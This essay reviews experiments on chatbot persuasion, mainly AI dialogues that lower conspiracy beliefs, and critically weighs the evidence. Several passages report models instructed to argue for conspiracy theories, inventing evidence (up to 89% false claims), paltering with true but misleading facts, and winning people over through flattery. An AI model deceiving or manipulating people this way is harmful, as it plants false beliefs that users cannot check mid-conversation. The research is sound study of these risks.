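A team at Washington University in St. Louis and the California Institute of Technology tested a related method before the 2024 election on 4,293 registered voters recruited through the polling company YouGov (WashU, 2026). Some read a short AI-written article warning them about a false election rumour, and then everyone read a persuasive article promoting the rumour. The warning lowered confidence in the rumour by 0.55 points on a 10-point scale, and the effect was smaller a week later. This is independent evidence that AI-written corrections can work on a politically charged subject. It does not replicate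 the dialogues, because nobody talked to a model or gave their own reasons, and the warning came before the false claim instead of after it.

All the participants in these studies were in the United States. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, say that research on persuasion by language models has been almost entirely in English and in the Global North. They expect models to persuade less evenly where training data are thin or come from another culture. For example, a model trained on French sources may be a poor fit for people in Cameroon.

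### Who took part and what they may have guessed

Most participants were people who take online surveys, and they had agreed to talk to a chatbot before they knew what it would argue. Outside an experiment, people have to want to talk to it. Rabb and colleagues see this as the main obstacle to practical use, and add that believers may think a debunking chatbot is part of the conspiracy.

In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit the debunking dialogue, compared with 3 in the chat about cats and dogs and none who read the fact sheet. Costello, Rabb and colleagues counted everyone who quit as having unchanged beliefs, which is a sensible precaution. But as in 2024, none of these projects set out to recruit people who organise around a conspiracy theory.

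The results also rely on people's ratings of their own beliefs. These ratings are a reasonable measure of confidence but a poor guide to what someone will share, vote for or say to friends. In the Kirk experiment, the dialogue had no effect on reported support for political violence, but support was already low in every group and had little room to fall.

Participants may also have guessed what answers the researchers wanted and given them, which psychologists call a demand effect. Rabb and colleagues designed their warning message to test for this. The message made the study's purpose obvious but offered no evidence, and it lowered belief by only about 4 points. They conclude that demand effects cannot explain the result, and they also cite studies that found very little sign of such effects in online surveys.

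The argument is strong but not conclusive. Reading one warning at the end of a chat about working from home puts less pressure on a person than spending several minutes with a courteous opponent who keeps returning to the subject. That difference in pressure could explain some of the 9-point gap between the warning and the dialogue.

The election experiments suggest that some participants may have given the answer that the conversation seemed to call for. In the smaller experiment, a model that contradicted people without using facts lowered their belief in decisive fraud by 3.3 points, about as much as the model that answered their reasons. But confidence in people's own claims barely changed after contradiction (a rise of 0.1 points), while answering their reasons lowered it by 3.1 points. A wish to please the researchers should have lowered both ratings. The personal claims are therefore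 better evidence that the content of the replies mattered, and most of the other experiments used them as their main measure.

### Is this only short-term attitude change?

Wardle and colleagues published a broader criticism in the journal *Media and Communication* in July 2026. They argue that experiments of this kind treat persuasion as a short-term change in attitude, measured by surveys before and after, and treat the model as a stimulus that is the same for everyone. They point out that communication researchers see persuasion as a process that unfolds over time and includes what people do afterwards and where they look for information. People also respond to what they imagine the chatbot to be, which for one person may be a neutral expert and for another a mouthpiece for the company that built it.

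It is unfair to call the 2024 paper, their main example, "short-term". Its researchers asked about the same belief again two months later, and Rabb and colleagues did so after five weeks. The criticism fits better where follow-ups measured something else, as with Trump and Kirk. It still has some merit for the longest follow-up, which could not show whether people had started to check claims differently or had merely kept a lower rating in mind.

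Wardle and colleagues also object that a randomised experiment cannot control its central variable here, because the model writes a different conversation for each person. In the 2024 data, it wrote about 1.4 million words from one paragraph of instructions. This does not undermine the finding that belief fell, because random assignment still shows the average effect of talking to a chatbot with those instructions, just as a trial can show whether psychotherapy helps although no two sessions are alike. The variety does make it much harder to tell which part of the conversation reduced belief, and Wardle and colleagues are right that the effect of a participant's deference to a machine could be mistaken for the effect of its arguments.

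Wardle and colleagues' most useful contribution comes from reading the transcripts of people who were not persuaded. Some thought the chatbot was naive for believing official sources. One told it, "I can't argue with a computer", and another was sick of talking to "a pile of wires". This kind of resistance was central among the participants most invested in their theory. They suggest that such conversations may have strengthened some people's beliefs and left them more suspicious of AI in general.

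To find out whether debunking dialogues strengthened some people's beliefs, researchers can check whether more people became surer of their theory after a dialogue than in the control condition, and whether they were still surer two months later. Angry replies do not show that a belief grew stronger. The 2024 experiments recorded the ratings needed for this check, at least among the people who came back.

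## Testing whether evidence changed minds

The debunking dialogues are rational persuasion only if reasons caused people to change their minds. Belief fell after the model gave reasons, but something else in the conversation may have caused the drop.

The 2024 experiments could not show which features of the debunking dialogues lowered belief ratings. Each dialogue combined evidence with courtesy, long replies, personal attention and whatever authority people grant a machine, and any of these could have had an effect. To find out which mattered, researchers can repeat the experiment with one feature removed at a time. The dialogue needed that feature if most of the effect disappears without it, but not if belief falls just as far.

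Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two experiments of this kind with a total of 2,193 American adults.

### Eight versions of the dialogue

In the first experiment, 1,290 people named a conspiracy theory, explained why they believed it and rated a one-sentence summary, much as in 2024. They then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the standard dialogue or one of seven variations.

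| Condition | What changed | People | Fall in belief (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | Nothing | 333 | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| No facts | The model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |
| Informing only | The model had to give accurate information, not to persuade | 127 | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| Short replies | The model had to be as brief as it could | 137 | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
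| Declared aim | People read beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
| Debate | People read that they would be debating the AI | 131 | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |
| Broader summary | The rated sentence left out the person's own evidence | 164 | 13.3 | 9.7 to 16.9 |
| Earlier rating | People rated the theory before setting out their evidence | 137 | 10.3 | 6.8 to 13.8 |

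These are simple before-and-after differences, because the first experiment had no control condition.

Only the no-facts condition was clearly weaker than the standard dialogue. The researchers still told the model to present the theory as false, but forbade it to use counterevidence, alternative explanations or any other reasoning. It used stories, analogies and emotional appeals instead. Of its first replies, 91% encouraged people to think about others, such as the victims of 9/11 and the emergency workers, and 2% drew on credible sources, compared with 80% in the standard dialogue. Among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 5.7% ended below it, compared with 16.5% after the standard dialogue.

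Two of the other conditions tested whether the fall in belief came from the way the researchers had measured it. Belief fell by 13.3 points even when the sentence people rated left out their own evidence, which it often includes. So the fall cannot be mainly due to people giving up one detail, such as a photo, while still believing the theory. Writing about a belief at length might also change how confident a person feels, but belief fell by about the same amount when people gave the first rating before writing.

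The experiment also showed that the model's thanks and compliments were not necessary for a large effect. In the informing-only and short-reply conditions, the model did far less to build rapport, yet the researchers did not detect a weaker effect. In the no-facts condition, it built as much rapport as in the standard dialogue, but belief fell by only about a third as much, so warmth without evidence did not produce a large effect.

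### How much survives without facts

The standard dialogue lowered belief by 10.9 points and the no-facts dialogue by 3.8, about 35% as much. This percentage is very uncertain, with Costello and colleagues estimating a range from 1% to 72%.

It is probably also too high, because ratings drift down a little even when nobody argues with people. In the control condition of the second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points after a chat on an unrelated subject. Subtracting 1.4 from both figures leaves 2.4 points out of 9.5, or about a quarter. This correction is rough because the 1.4 points come from a different sample talking to a different model.

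The share looks smaller still for false theories. The researchers had a web-searching language model judge how true each theory was, and it classed about 70% of those in the first experiment as false or mostly false. For these, the no-facts dialogue lowered belief by 2.9 points, which is 22% of the 13.4-point drop from the standard dialogue, before any allowance for drift.

The 22% and 35% figures don't measure how much of the effect came from manipulation. An AI's disagreement is itself slightly relevant evidence, because the AI was trained on a vast amount of text. The no-facts conversations also contained about seven factual claims each, despite the instruction, though hardly any were specific. The remaining effect can't all be counted as rational persuasion either, because adding facts to a conversation also makes the speaker sound knowledgeable.

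The no-facts instruction did more than remove facts, as Costello and colleagues acknowledge. It also removed sources and precise detail, and made some of the conversations worse. One participant complained that the AI "didn't really address my questions". Some people may have kept their belief because the replies seemed evasive.

### What the null results can and cannot rule out

The declared aim, the debate framing and the shorter replies may have made a difference that the experiment was too small to detect. With between 127 and 164 people in each of these groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect. It could easily have missed a 3-point drop in the dialogue's effect.

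The researchers can be more confident that a large effect remained. For each of the six conditions, they estimate a probability of at least 97% that the dialogue kept at least half of its standard effect. The estimate is least certain for the condition in which people knew the model would try to persuade them. In that condition, the dialogue kept an estimated 84% of its effect, with an interval from 49% to 125%.

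Costello and colleagues overstate what they did when they say the declared-aim condition removed the AI's apparent neutrality. The instructions told participants in this condition that the AI would try to persuade them that their belief was untrue, but then reminded them that "the AI is neutral and non-judgmental". Everyone in the experiment read that reminder. The condition is therefore a weak test of whether the AI's supposed neutrality made people trust it. How declaring the aim affects consent is a separate question.

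Removing one feature of the dialogues at a time can also miss the effects of features that compensate for each other. Courtesy and length, for example, might each make up for the absence of the other, so removing only one could leave the result unchanged even if both contribute. The researchers didn't remove several features together, so they can show that no single one was necessary, but not that the features contributed nothing.

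### A single message instead of a conversation

The second experiment, with 903 people, used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and included a control condition. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard dialogue, by 11.8 after a single message tailored to the person's reasons, and by 1.4 in the control condition. After subtracting the change in the control condition, the single message had an estimated 79% of the standard dialogue's effect (interval 58% to 101%).

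More people dropped out of the dialogue condition (5.1%) than the single-message condition (0.8%). When the researchers counted dropouts as unmoved, the dialogue still lowered belief by 12.5 points more than the control condition did, and the single message lowered it by 10.3 points more.

The result makes it less likely that the model wore people down by answering every objection until they gave in, or that people felt they owed a courteous opponent a lower belief rating after several minutes of conversation. Someone who reads a single message has no opponent to placate and has raised no objections for the model to answer.

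This also weakens the favourable verdict on the dialogues, which relied partly on participants being able to object and get an answer. That back-and-forth makes the procedure look like a conversation between equals, but it adds at most a modest amount to the effect. The person's own reasons still shape the message without it.

### Whether people were trusting the machine

If people lowered their ratings because a computer told them to, they should lower them less when they think the same arguments come from a person. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, which reports the 955-person experiment mentioned earlier. They told some participants that they were talking with an AI and others that they were talking with an "expert". All of them were talking with GPT-4o, which the researchers instructed to write more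 like a human in half of the conversations.

Neither the label nor the style made a detectable difference. Confidence fell by about 10 points among the 506 people who had named a conspiracy theory. The other 449 discussed a different kind of belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim, and their confidence fell by about 5 points.

The experiment is a weaker test than it first appears, because "expert" doesn't necessarily mean a human. In their comments afterwards, 45% of the expert group clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Dropout was high in both groups (47.5% in the expert group and 42.7% in the other). The result held when Boissin and colleagues assumed that dropouts had kept their original beliefs, and when they excluded people who had suspected an AI. Boissin cautioned in an interview with PsyPost that the result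 "does not mean that source effects never matter" (Dolan, 2025, *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*).

In a later experiment, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*) had people discuss COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a chatbot. They told some participants that it was an AI, and others that they were talking with a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The model had the same instructions in every case. Confidence in the theories fell by about 7 points among those told it was an AI and by about 13 among those told it was a person.

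Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite because they expected people to find a machine more neutral and less threatening. Instead, participants rated the supposed human as more neutral, and those who saw their partner as more neutral changed their minds more. However, the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking with a human. These people did not differ noticeably in initial belief, age or education, but they may have been more suspicious in general. If so, excluding them would make the human label look more effective than it was.

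The AI label did not increase persuasion in either experiment, so the effect does not depend on special deference to machines. But Ballot and colleagues also found that people responded quite differently to arguments produced from the same instructions, depending on who they thought was speaking. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* provides similar evidence. People who received the stronger of its two treatments rated the model's persuasiveness 0.31 standard deviations lower and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

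Trust in AI matters in the conspiracy experiments too. Costello and colleagues combined the second *Just the Facts* experiment with the two from 2024. The 2,594 participants had all said beforehand how much they trusted "new AI technologies like ChatGPT". Compared with the control condition, the dialogue lowered belief by 17.4 points among people with high trust (one standard deviation above average) and by 10.7 points among people with low trust (one standard deviation below).

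Trust in AI strengthened the effect, but people with low trust still changed their minds considerably. But "low trust" here is fairly mild. In the most recent experiment, it corresponds to about 2.7 on a seven-point scale, close to "somewhat disagree". A person can also be wary of AI in general and still expect a chatbot to know the temperature at which steel weakens.

### Who changed their minds, and what they had read

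If the evidence changed people's minds, those who care more about evidence should have changed theirs more. About 12 days after the first 2024 experiment, 623 participants completed a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, the tendency to revise one's beliefs in light of evidence. For example, they said whether they agreed that what you believe is more important than the evidence against it. The dialogue lowered belief by 19.8 points among the more open-minded (one standard deviation above average) and by 12.3 points among the less open-minded.

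This fits the prediction, but people answered the questionnaire after the dialogue, so some who had just changed their minds may have concluded that they must be open-minded. The debunking and control groups had almost the same average score, which makes that explanation less likely. Still, Costello and colleagues call the statistical evidence equivocal on one of their two measures.

Another result, from the second *Just the Facts* experiment, fits less well with the idea that believers mainly lack information. If they did, people who had already heard many arguments against their theory should have learned less from the model and changed less, but they changed about as much as everyone else. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that the arguments these people had heard before were generic or poor. But people who called the earlier arguments weak were somewhat harder to persuade. They may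 dismiss counterevidence, or their theories may be closer to the truth, so the arguments against those theories really are weaker.

The researchers also used GPT-4o to rate the AI's first reply in each conversation for 16 persuasive strategies, which they then combined into five groups. Belief fell more in conversations where this reply relied more on facts and rebuttal (4.9 points per standard deviation) or on sources and experts (3.2 points). Rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy had no clear association with belief change.

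GPT-4.1 extracted every factual claim from the replies in both experiments, and Gemini 3 Flash sorted the claims by type. Conversations with a greater number of specific, checkable facts did not produce more belief change, and the estimated effect of one extra fact was almost exactly zero. Belief tended to fall further when a larger share of the claims were logical inferences, such as the argument that thousands of people would have had to keep a faked moon landing secret for over 50 years. Each additional 10 percentage points of such claims went with a further fall of about 1.5 points. Belief tended to fall less when a larger share of the claims were moral or political.

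These associations are weaker evidence than the comparison between conditions. The researchers did not vary how many inferences the model made, and the model may have produced good inferences more easily against theories that were already easy to refute. The association is no longer statistically significant when measured by the number of inferences instead of their share. The coding is also uncertain because language models did it, and they may classify "facts and evidence" differently from a careful reader. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to extract claims whether or not they were true, so the counts measure how factual a reply sounds rather than how accurate it is.

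Participants also gave their own explanations. Most of those whose belief had fallen credited the facts, evidence or logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. Among those whose belief had not fallen, some complained of weak evidence or bias, and one wrote, "I wanted their sources." But participants were answering a question about what they had found persuasive in the AI's comments, which encourages answers about content. They also may not know what persuaded them, and it is more flattering to credit good evidence than an AI that sounded knowledgeable.

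### Giving reasons and assessing them

The evidence so far shows that dialogues containing facts and arguments work much better than dialogues without them. This does not show that people assessed the facts and arguments. Rational persuasion requires the speaker to give reasons and the listener to recognise those reasons and change their mind because of them.

The conversations left participants little time to check the evidence. The standard dialogue in the first experiment contained about 26 factual claims and more than 1,200 words from the model. If it took as long as the 2024 conversations, which averaged 8.4 minutes, participants saw a new claim roughly every 19 seconds, while also reading and typing. With GPT-5.2, the number of claims rose to about 43. One reply cited the National Institute of Standards and Technology for the claim that steel in the twin towers had reached 1,000°C.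 Hardly any participant could have known whether that was right, and nobody could have checked 26 such claims before giving the second rating.

According to this objection, the facts worked mainly by making the model sound like an expert. People would have seen precise figures, named institutions and an answer to everything, and concluded that they knew too little to argue. The no-facts condition cannot refute this, because it removed the evidence and the signs of expertise together. The finding about sources and experts cannot refute it either, because an appeal to expert agreement is an appeal to authority.

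The short replies are some evidence against the idea that people gave in to sheer volume. They had half as many words and about a third fewer claims, and belief still fell by 13.8 points. If volume had persuaded people, shorter replies should have weakened the effect. The researchers could have missed a weakening of a few points, and about 18 claims are still too many to check. But the number of specific facts had zero association with belief change, which is further evidence that people weren't simply overwhelmed.

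People who doubted AI still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than people in the control condition, so trust in AI cannot be the whole explanation. In the no-facts dialogue, an advanced AI told people plainly that their theory was false, and they mostly kept believing it. People who defer to an authority usually accept its verdict without asking for reasons, but these participants needed reasons, or at least something that looked like reasons.

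Differences between theories also suggest that the quality of the arguments mattered. Across the conditions that used evidence, belief fell by about 20 points for the moon landing hoax and 17 for the theory that 9/11 was an inside job, but it did not fall at all for theories about MK-Ultra, a real CIA project. The model was presumably just as fluent on MK-Ultra, but it had much less evidence against those theories. However, only 17 people discussed MK-Ultra in these conditions, and in the second experiment, which had a control group, the effect did not differ significantly between topics. A separate test is needed to find out whether a model can persuade as well with false claims.

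The objection also assumes that people must be able to assess either all of an argument or none of it. Someone who doubts that burning jet fuel could bring down a tower, because it doesn't melt steel, has to trust the model that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point. But they can see for themselves that, if this is true, their argument fails. Judging whether thousands of people could keep a secret requires even less trust, because anyone who has tried to keep one among colleagues can draw on that experience.

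Relying on someone else for facts is often reasonable. A patient who cannot read an X-ray has good reason to stay off a broken ankle once the radiologist has described the fracture. If rational persuasion required listeners to verify every premise, almost nobody could be rationally persuaded of anything in medicine, history or engineering. Conspiracy believers would then be no worse off than the rest of us, since they too took their facts from someone. Such trust is reasonable when the speaker is usually right about the subject and the listener has no sign that the speaker is slanting the facts.

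The standard dialogue is vulnerable on the second condition. The researchers had instructed the model to persuade people "very effectively", but had told participants that it was neutral. Trust that rests on a misleading description is less well founded, even if every fact is correct. The informing-only condition is less vulnerable because the model's instructions came much closer to the description, and belief still fell by 11.6 points. A hidden aim was therefore not necessary to change people's minds, although the model had one in every standard dialogue.

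Researchers don't yet know how much of the effect came from people following the arguments and how much from their being impressed. To separate the two, they could compare good arguments with bad ones that are equally detailed, fluent and full of sources. They could also withdraw a claim afterwards. Suppose a participant doubted that Lee Harvey Oswald could have made the shot, learned that he had been a Marine sharpshooter, and lowered their rating of the conspiracy theory. If the researchers then said that the claim about his service record was wrong, a participant persuaded by it should become more confident in the theory again, unless the model had given them other good reasons to doubt it. A participant who had only been impressed by a well-informed opponent might not see why the correction mattered. *Just the Facts* includes neither test, and a rating from 0 to 100 can't show which of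 the two caused a change in belief.

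## Testing whether the same method works for falsehoods

Having a model argue for something false can also test whether people follow its evidence or are merely impressed by it. If people judge evidence well, a false theory should be harder to argue for, because less of the real evidence supports it. A truth advantage is the degree to which a persuader moves people further towards true beliefs than towards false ones. If the dialogues have no truth advantage, their success against conspiracy theories is little evidence that people reasoned well, because the same people might have moved just as far towards false beliefs.

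### How accurate the original dialogues were

In the 2024 experiments, the model's claims seem to have been accurate. Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker to assess all 128 claims in a set of example conversations covering the 11 main types of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 claims true, one misleading and none false, and found no political bias in any of them.

This is a good record, but the sample was small. The researchers chose conversations typical of popular theories, about which a model probably has the most reliable material, so it may have made more mistakes about obscure ones. The fact-checker also rated individual claims, so the ratings don't show whether the model left out facts that favoured the theory.

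Persuasive models are not always this accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the models' claims averaged 77 out of 100 for accuracy, and 19% were mostly inaccurate.

The 2024 experiments showed that a largely accurate model could weaken beliefs that were mostly false. Costello and colleagues called it a key open question whether the method would work as well for false content. They also suggested that a model free to lie might have more compelling arguments.

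### The few people who named a true theory

A small part of the 2024 data is relevant to the question, because the model also had to argue against true theories. In Study 2, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo grade each theory's plausibility on a five-point scale. Only about 19 participants (1.2%) had named a theory that received the highest grade. All of these theories described real events, such as MK-Ultra and ECHELON, an international surveillance programme.

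Among these people, belief rose by 6.5 points compared with the control condition, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 39.4 points to a rise of 52.5. The dialogues could therefore have reduced belief in true theories three times as much as they reduced belief in Study 2 overall, or they could have increased it sharply. The subgroup is too small to show that the method doesn't weaken true beliefs.

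Costello and colleagues also compared these people with everyone else and found a difference of 20.6 points, with a much narrower interval (8.0 to 33.1). The narrower interval is not necessarily firmer evidence, because a comparison is not normally more certain than the estimate for the small group in it. The calculation presumably used the hundreds of other participants to estimate how much ratings vary, which is reasonable only if the 19 or so people resembled them.

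The dialogues seem to have worked less well when there was less evidence against a theory. Belief fell by 16.3 points for the theories graded least plausible, which 30.3% of participants had named. For the second most plausible grade, a mixture of true statements and harmless theories, it fell by only 5.5 points, which was not statistically significant. However, GPT-4 Turbo both graded the theories and argued against them, so the pattern may partly reflect which theories it treated as false.

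Even a large sample of true theories would not have answered the main question, which is whether people can tell real evidence from invented evidence. Answering it requires a model that is allowed to lie. The researchers had not given the model permission to invent evidence, so it could offer little against a true theory such as MK-Ultra.

### Arguing for conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* reports four such experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75. Costello and colleagues then randomly assigned participants to a debunking dialogue or to what they called a "bunking" dialogue, in which the model argued for the theory. In every experiment except the third, they allowed the model to invent evidence in both kinds of dialogue.

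The researchers chose people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways, which would have made the comparison unfair. A language model with web search later classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so bunking nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood. The model also checked the factual claims in the conversations.

The table shows the average change in belief and what share of the model's checkable claims supporting the theory were false. It leaves out GPT-5.2, a fourth model in the last experiment, which mostly did not follow the instruction to argue for the theories.

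| Experiment | Model | Rise after bunking (points) | Fall after debunking (points) | False claims when bunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,092 people) | GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| 2 (814 people) | Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| 3 (818 people) | Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| 4 (1,272 people, all models) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
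| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| 4 | Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, bunking worked about as well as debunking. The intervals are consistent with debunking having an advantage of at most about 1 point in the first experiment and 3.6 points in the second. None of the experiments had a control condition. Ratings tend to fall slightly on their own, so including one would probably have made debunking look a little weaker and bunking a little stronger.

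One participant in the second experiment began with a belief rating of 49 for the theory that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. GPT-4o agreed with the theory and invented evidence for it. The participant first worried tentatively that the chemicals might affect more than behaviour, and later said that people needed to stand up to those in power. After the conversation, their rating was 99. This is an extreme case, like the Miami conversation, but nothing in the participant's replies suggests that they noticed the evidence was fake.

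Participants also rated the model more highly when it argued for the theory. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of its arguments at 4.11 out of 5 after bunking and 3.84 after debunking. They also found the bunking model more informative and collaborative, and their trust in AI rose slightly more. This makes sense, since the bunking model was agreeing with something they already half believed. But people praised invented evidence too, so when participants in the debunking experiments credit the model's good evidence, that is weak support for the method.

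The two groups rated the model about equally unbiased, although the researchers had told it to argue for one side in every conversation. In one sentence on the pooled results of all four experiments, the paper reports that participants rated the debunking model higher. This conflicts with the results of the individual experiments and with the abstract, so it is probably a mistake.

### Larger changes and later corrections

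Although the average changes were similar, debunking produced more of the largest ones. In the first experiment, belief moved by at least 40 points in the intended direction for 16% of people after debunking and 7% after bunking. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing changes of this size.

The belief scale may explain part of this difference, because people who start above 60 can't rise by 40 points and people who start below 40 can't fall by that much. The average starting rating was 55, so more people probably lacked room to rise than to fall. A fairer comparison would match people by how far their ratings could move.

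The corrections are better evidence that truth helps. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after a second conversation corrected the false claims, ending 5.8 points below its level before the bunking. In the second experiment, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below its level before the bunking. The participant whose belief in the aircraft theory had reached 99 ended at 10.

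In the fourth experiment, people who had been through a debunking dialogue also had a correcting conversation. This removed the effect of bunking but not that of debunking. So even if people cannot tell true claims from false ones during the conversation, beliefs based on true claims may be more likely to last when someone checks them later.

This is close to the test of withdrawing a claim to see whether belief moves back, but the model's correction also included arguments against the theory, which is probably why belief fell below its starting point. People also got the correction within minutes, while someone who meets a dishonest chatbot outside an experiment may never get one.

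### Instructing the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer let GPT-4o invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, but the rise in belief after bunking shrank from 11.9 points to 4.6. They did not preregister this experiment separately, so they treat its results as exploratory.

Part of the change came from the 14.8% of bunking conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory at all. In many of them, the model started to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points.

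The model was also less persuasive when it did argue for the theory. Its effect in those conversations was roughly 7.6 points, or 64% of the standard model's effect without the accuracy instruction. On these figures, weaker persuasion accounts for about 4 points of the drop, and conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory account for about 3. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the conversations without such arguments, but on their own figures, those conversations appear to explain less than half of it.

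These results are some evidence that people respond to the quality of what they read. Requiring the model to argue from real evidence made it much less persuasive for the false side but barely less persuasive for the true side. If fluency and detail were enough to persuade people, this requirement should have mattered less, because the model still made about as many checkable claims per conversation.

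Belief in mostly false theories still rose. The model could increase belief by paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are each true, so a fact-checker who rated each sentence would find nothing wrong. For example, a model arguing that the US government staged 9/11 could point out that American military leaders proposed staging attacks in 1962 and blaming Cuba. That is true, but misleading if the model leaves out that the Kennedy administration rejected the plan.

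Paltering may also explain much of the persuasion in the other experiments. Costello and colleagues found that even in the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. In the fourth experiment, Claude made the smallest share of false claims of the three models in the table and raised belief the most. These comparisons are not randomised, and theories that a model can defend accurately may be more plausible to begin with. But they suggest that a persuader can raise belief without telling many outright lies.

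This also limits what the 2024 fact-check can establish. A debunking model can mislead with true statements too, by answering the weak parts of a person's case and skipping the strong ones. To rule this out, a reviewer who knew the evidence on each theory would have to judge whether the whole conversation presented it fairly.

### What people were willing to post

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it, both before and after the conversation. For ethical reasons, nobody posted anything.

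Debunking reduced the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the proportion willing to share a post against it by 22.2. After bunking by Claude, Gemini or Grok, the proportion willing to support the theory publicly rose by 4 to 9 points, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Across conversations where the models followed their instructions, debunking changed the posts about three times as much as bunking did.

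This is a truth advantage, and it is useful to anyone worried about the spread of false theories. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about sharing something that may be false, partly because it could damage their reputation. If so, participants may have doubted the bunking model's case more than their belief ratings showed, or they may have known that conspiracy theories are embarrassing.

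The second possibility is less favourable to the debunking dialogues. The difference between debunking and bunking was just as large among people whose belief had not moved in the model's direction, so some people in the debunking condition apparently became less willing to say something they believed as much as before. That may be good for social media, but it isn't the same as changing one's mind after recognising a reason to.

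### The argument from symmetry

A critic could use these results to argue that the 2024 debunking dialogues were manipulative, although almost everything the model said was true. On this argument, reasoning should lead people towards the truth more often than away from it. Since a persuasive model can lead people either way about equally well, whatever changes their minds cannot be reasoning. Influence that bypasses a person's reasoning is manipulation, even if it leaves them with a true belief.

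The problem with this argument is that equal results don't imply an absence of reasoning. Suppose a lawyer shows a careful juror a forged bank record. The juror weighs it sensibly against the other evidence and reaches the wrong verdict. In another trial, an honest lawyer shows an equally careful juror a genuine record, and that juror reaches the right verdict. The lawyers were equally persuasive and both jurors reasoned well, but only the juror who saw the forgery was manipulated.

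People in a dialogue are in the same position as the jurors because, as Costello and colleagues put it, they "cannot audit veracity mid-conversation". If a model is allowed to invent whatever evidence it needs, equal results are roughly what one would expect even from sensible people who cannot check that evidence. This also fits the earlier finding that the dialogues lose most of their effect when the model gives no facts.

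The juror's excuse does not apply to bad logic, because a careful listener can catch a bad inference without outside information. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested people on questions where this was sometimes possible. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 difficult questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct.

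On the last of the five questions, the model always disagreed with the student. It persuaded the student 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Before this conversation, 51% of students had the correct answer, and afterward 47% did. The instructions had warned students that the model might be wrong and told them to think critically.

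A record of wrong answers made a model less persuasive only when people learned about it. Across the experiments, when Jones and colleagues revealed the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been wrong persuaded people 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that had always been right. When the researchers didn't reveal the answer, the always-wrong model persuaded people 48% of the time and the always-right model 38%. They also found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion.

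These mistakes are harder to excuse than the juror's. A person who accepts a false answer to a probability puzzle usually has everything needed to reject it, and flattery is no reason to accept an answer. But the questions were so difficult that students did no better than guessing before the conversation, and they felt especially unsure about the last one. A truth advantage did appear when people were already very confident of their answer.

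The bunking experiments also used people who were unsure, and such people are probably the least able to spot a false claim. Neither set of experiments shows that a model could talk a well-informed sceptic into a conspiracy theory as easily as it talks a believer out of one.

The argument from symmetry therefore does not show that the 2024 dialogues were manipulative. It does support the more modest conclusion that a large fall in belief cannot show that the method was fair, because a dishonest persuader might have produced a change just as large.

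### Who or what is at fault

When a model talks someone into a falsehood, the hearer may have reasoned badly, the persuader may have been dishonest, or the safeguards may have failed to stop the persuader. The argument from symmetry depends on the first explanation, but either of the others could be correct.

The evidence that participants were at fault is mixed. They did not notice that the bunking model was one-sided, even though a consent form had warned them that the information might be inaccurate. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, which suggests that some of them relied on the source more than they should have. But people were less persuaded when the model had to argue for false theories using accurate claims, and most gave up what they had been told once someone corrected it. They seem to have responded to the evidence they were given but assumed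 too readily that it was real and complete.

The evidence of dishonesty is much stronger. When their instructions allowed them to invent evidence, the models in the table made many false claims, and up to 89% of one model's claims for the theories were false. Responsibility lies with whoever writes such instructions, in this case the researchers, who corrected the false claims afterwards.

The 2024 dialogues do not have this fault, as far as the fact-check can show. They have a milder one, which is that the researchers chose the conclusion in advance. A model told to talk people out of believing in MK-Ultra could avoid every false statement and still argue for a false conclusion.

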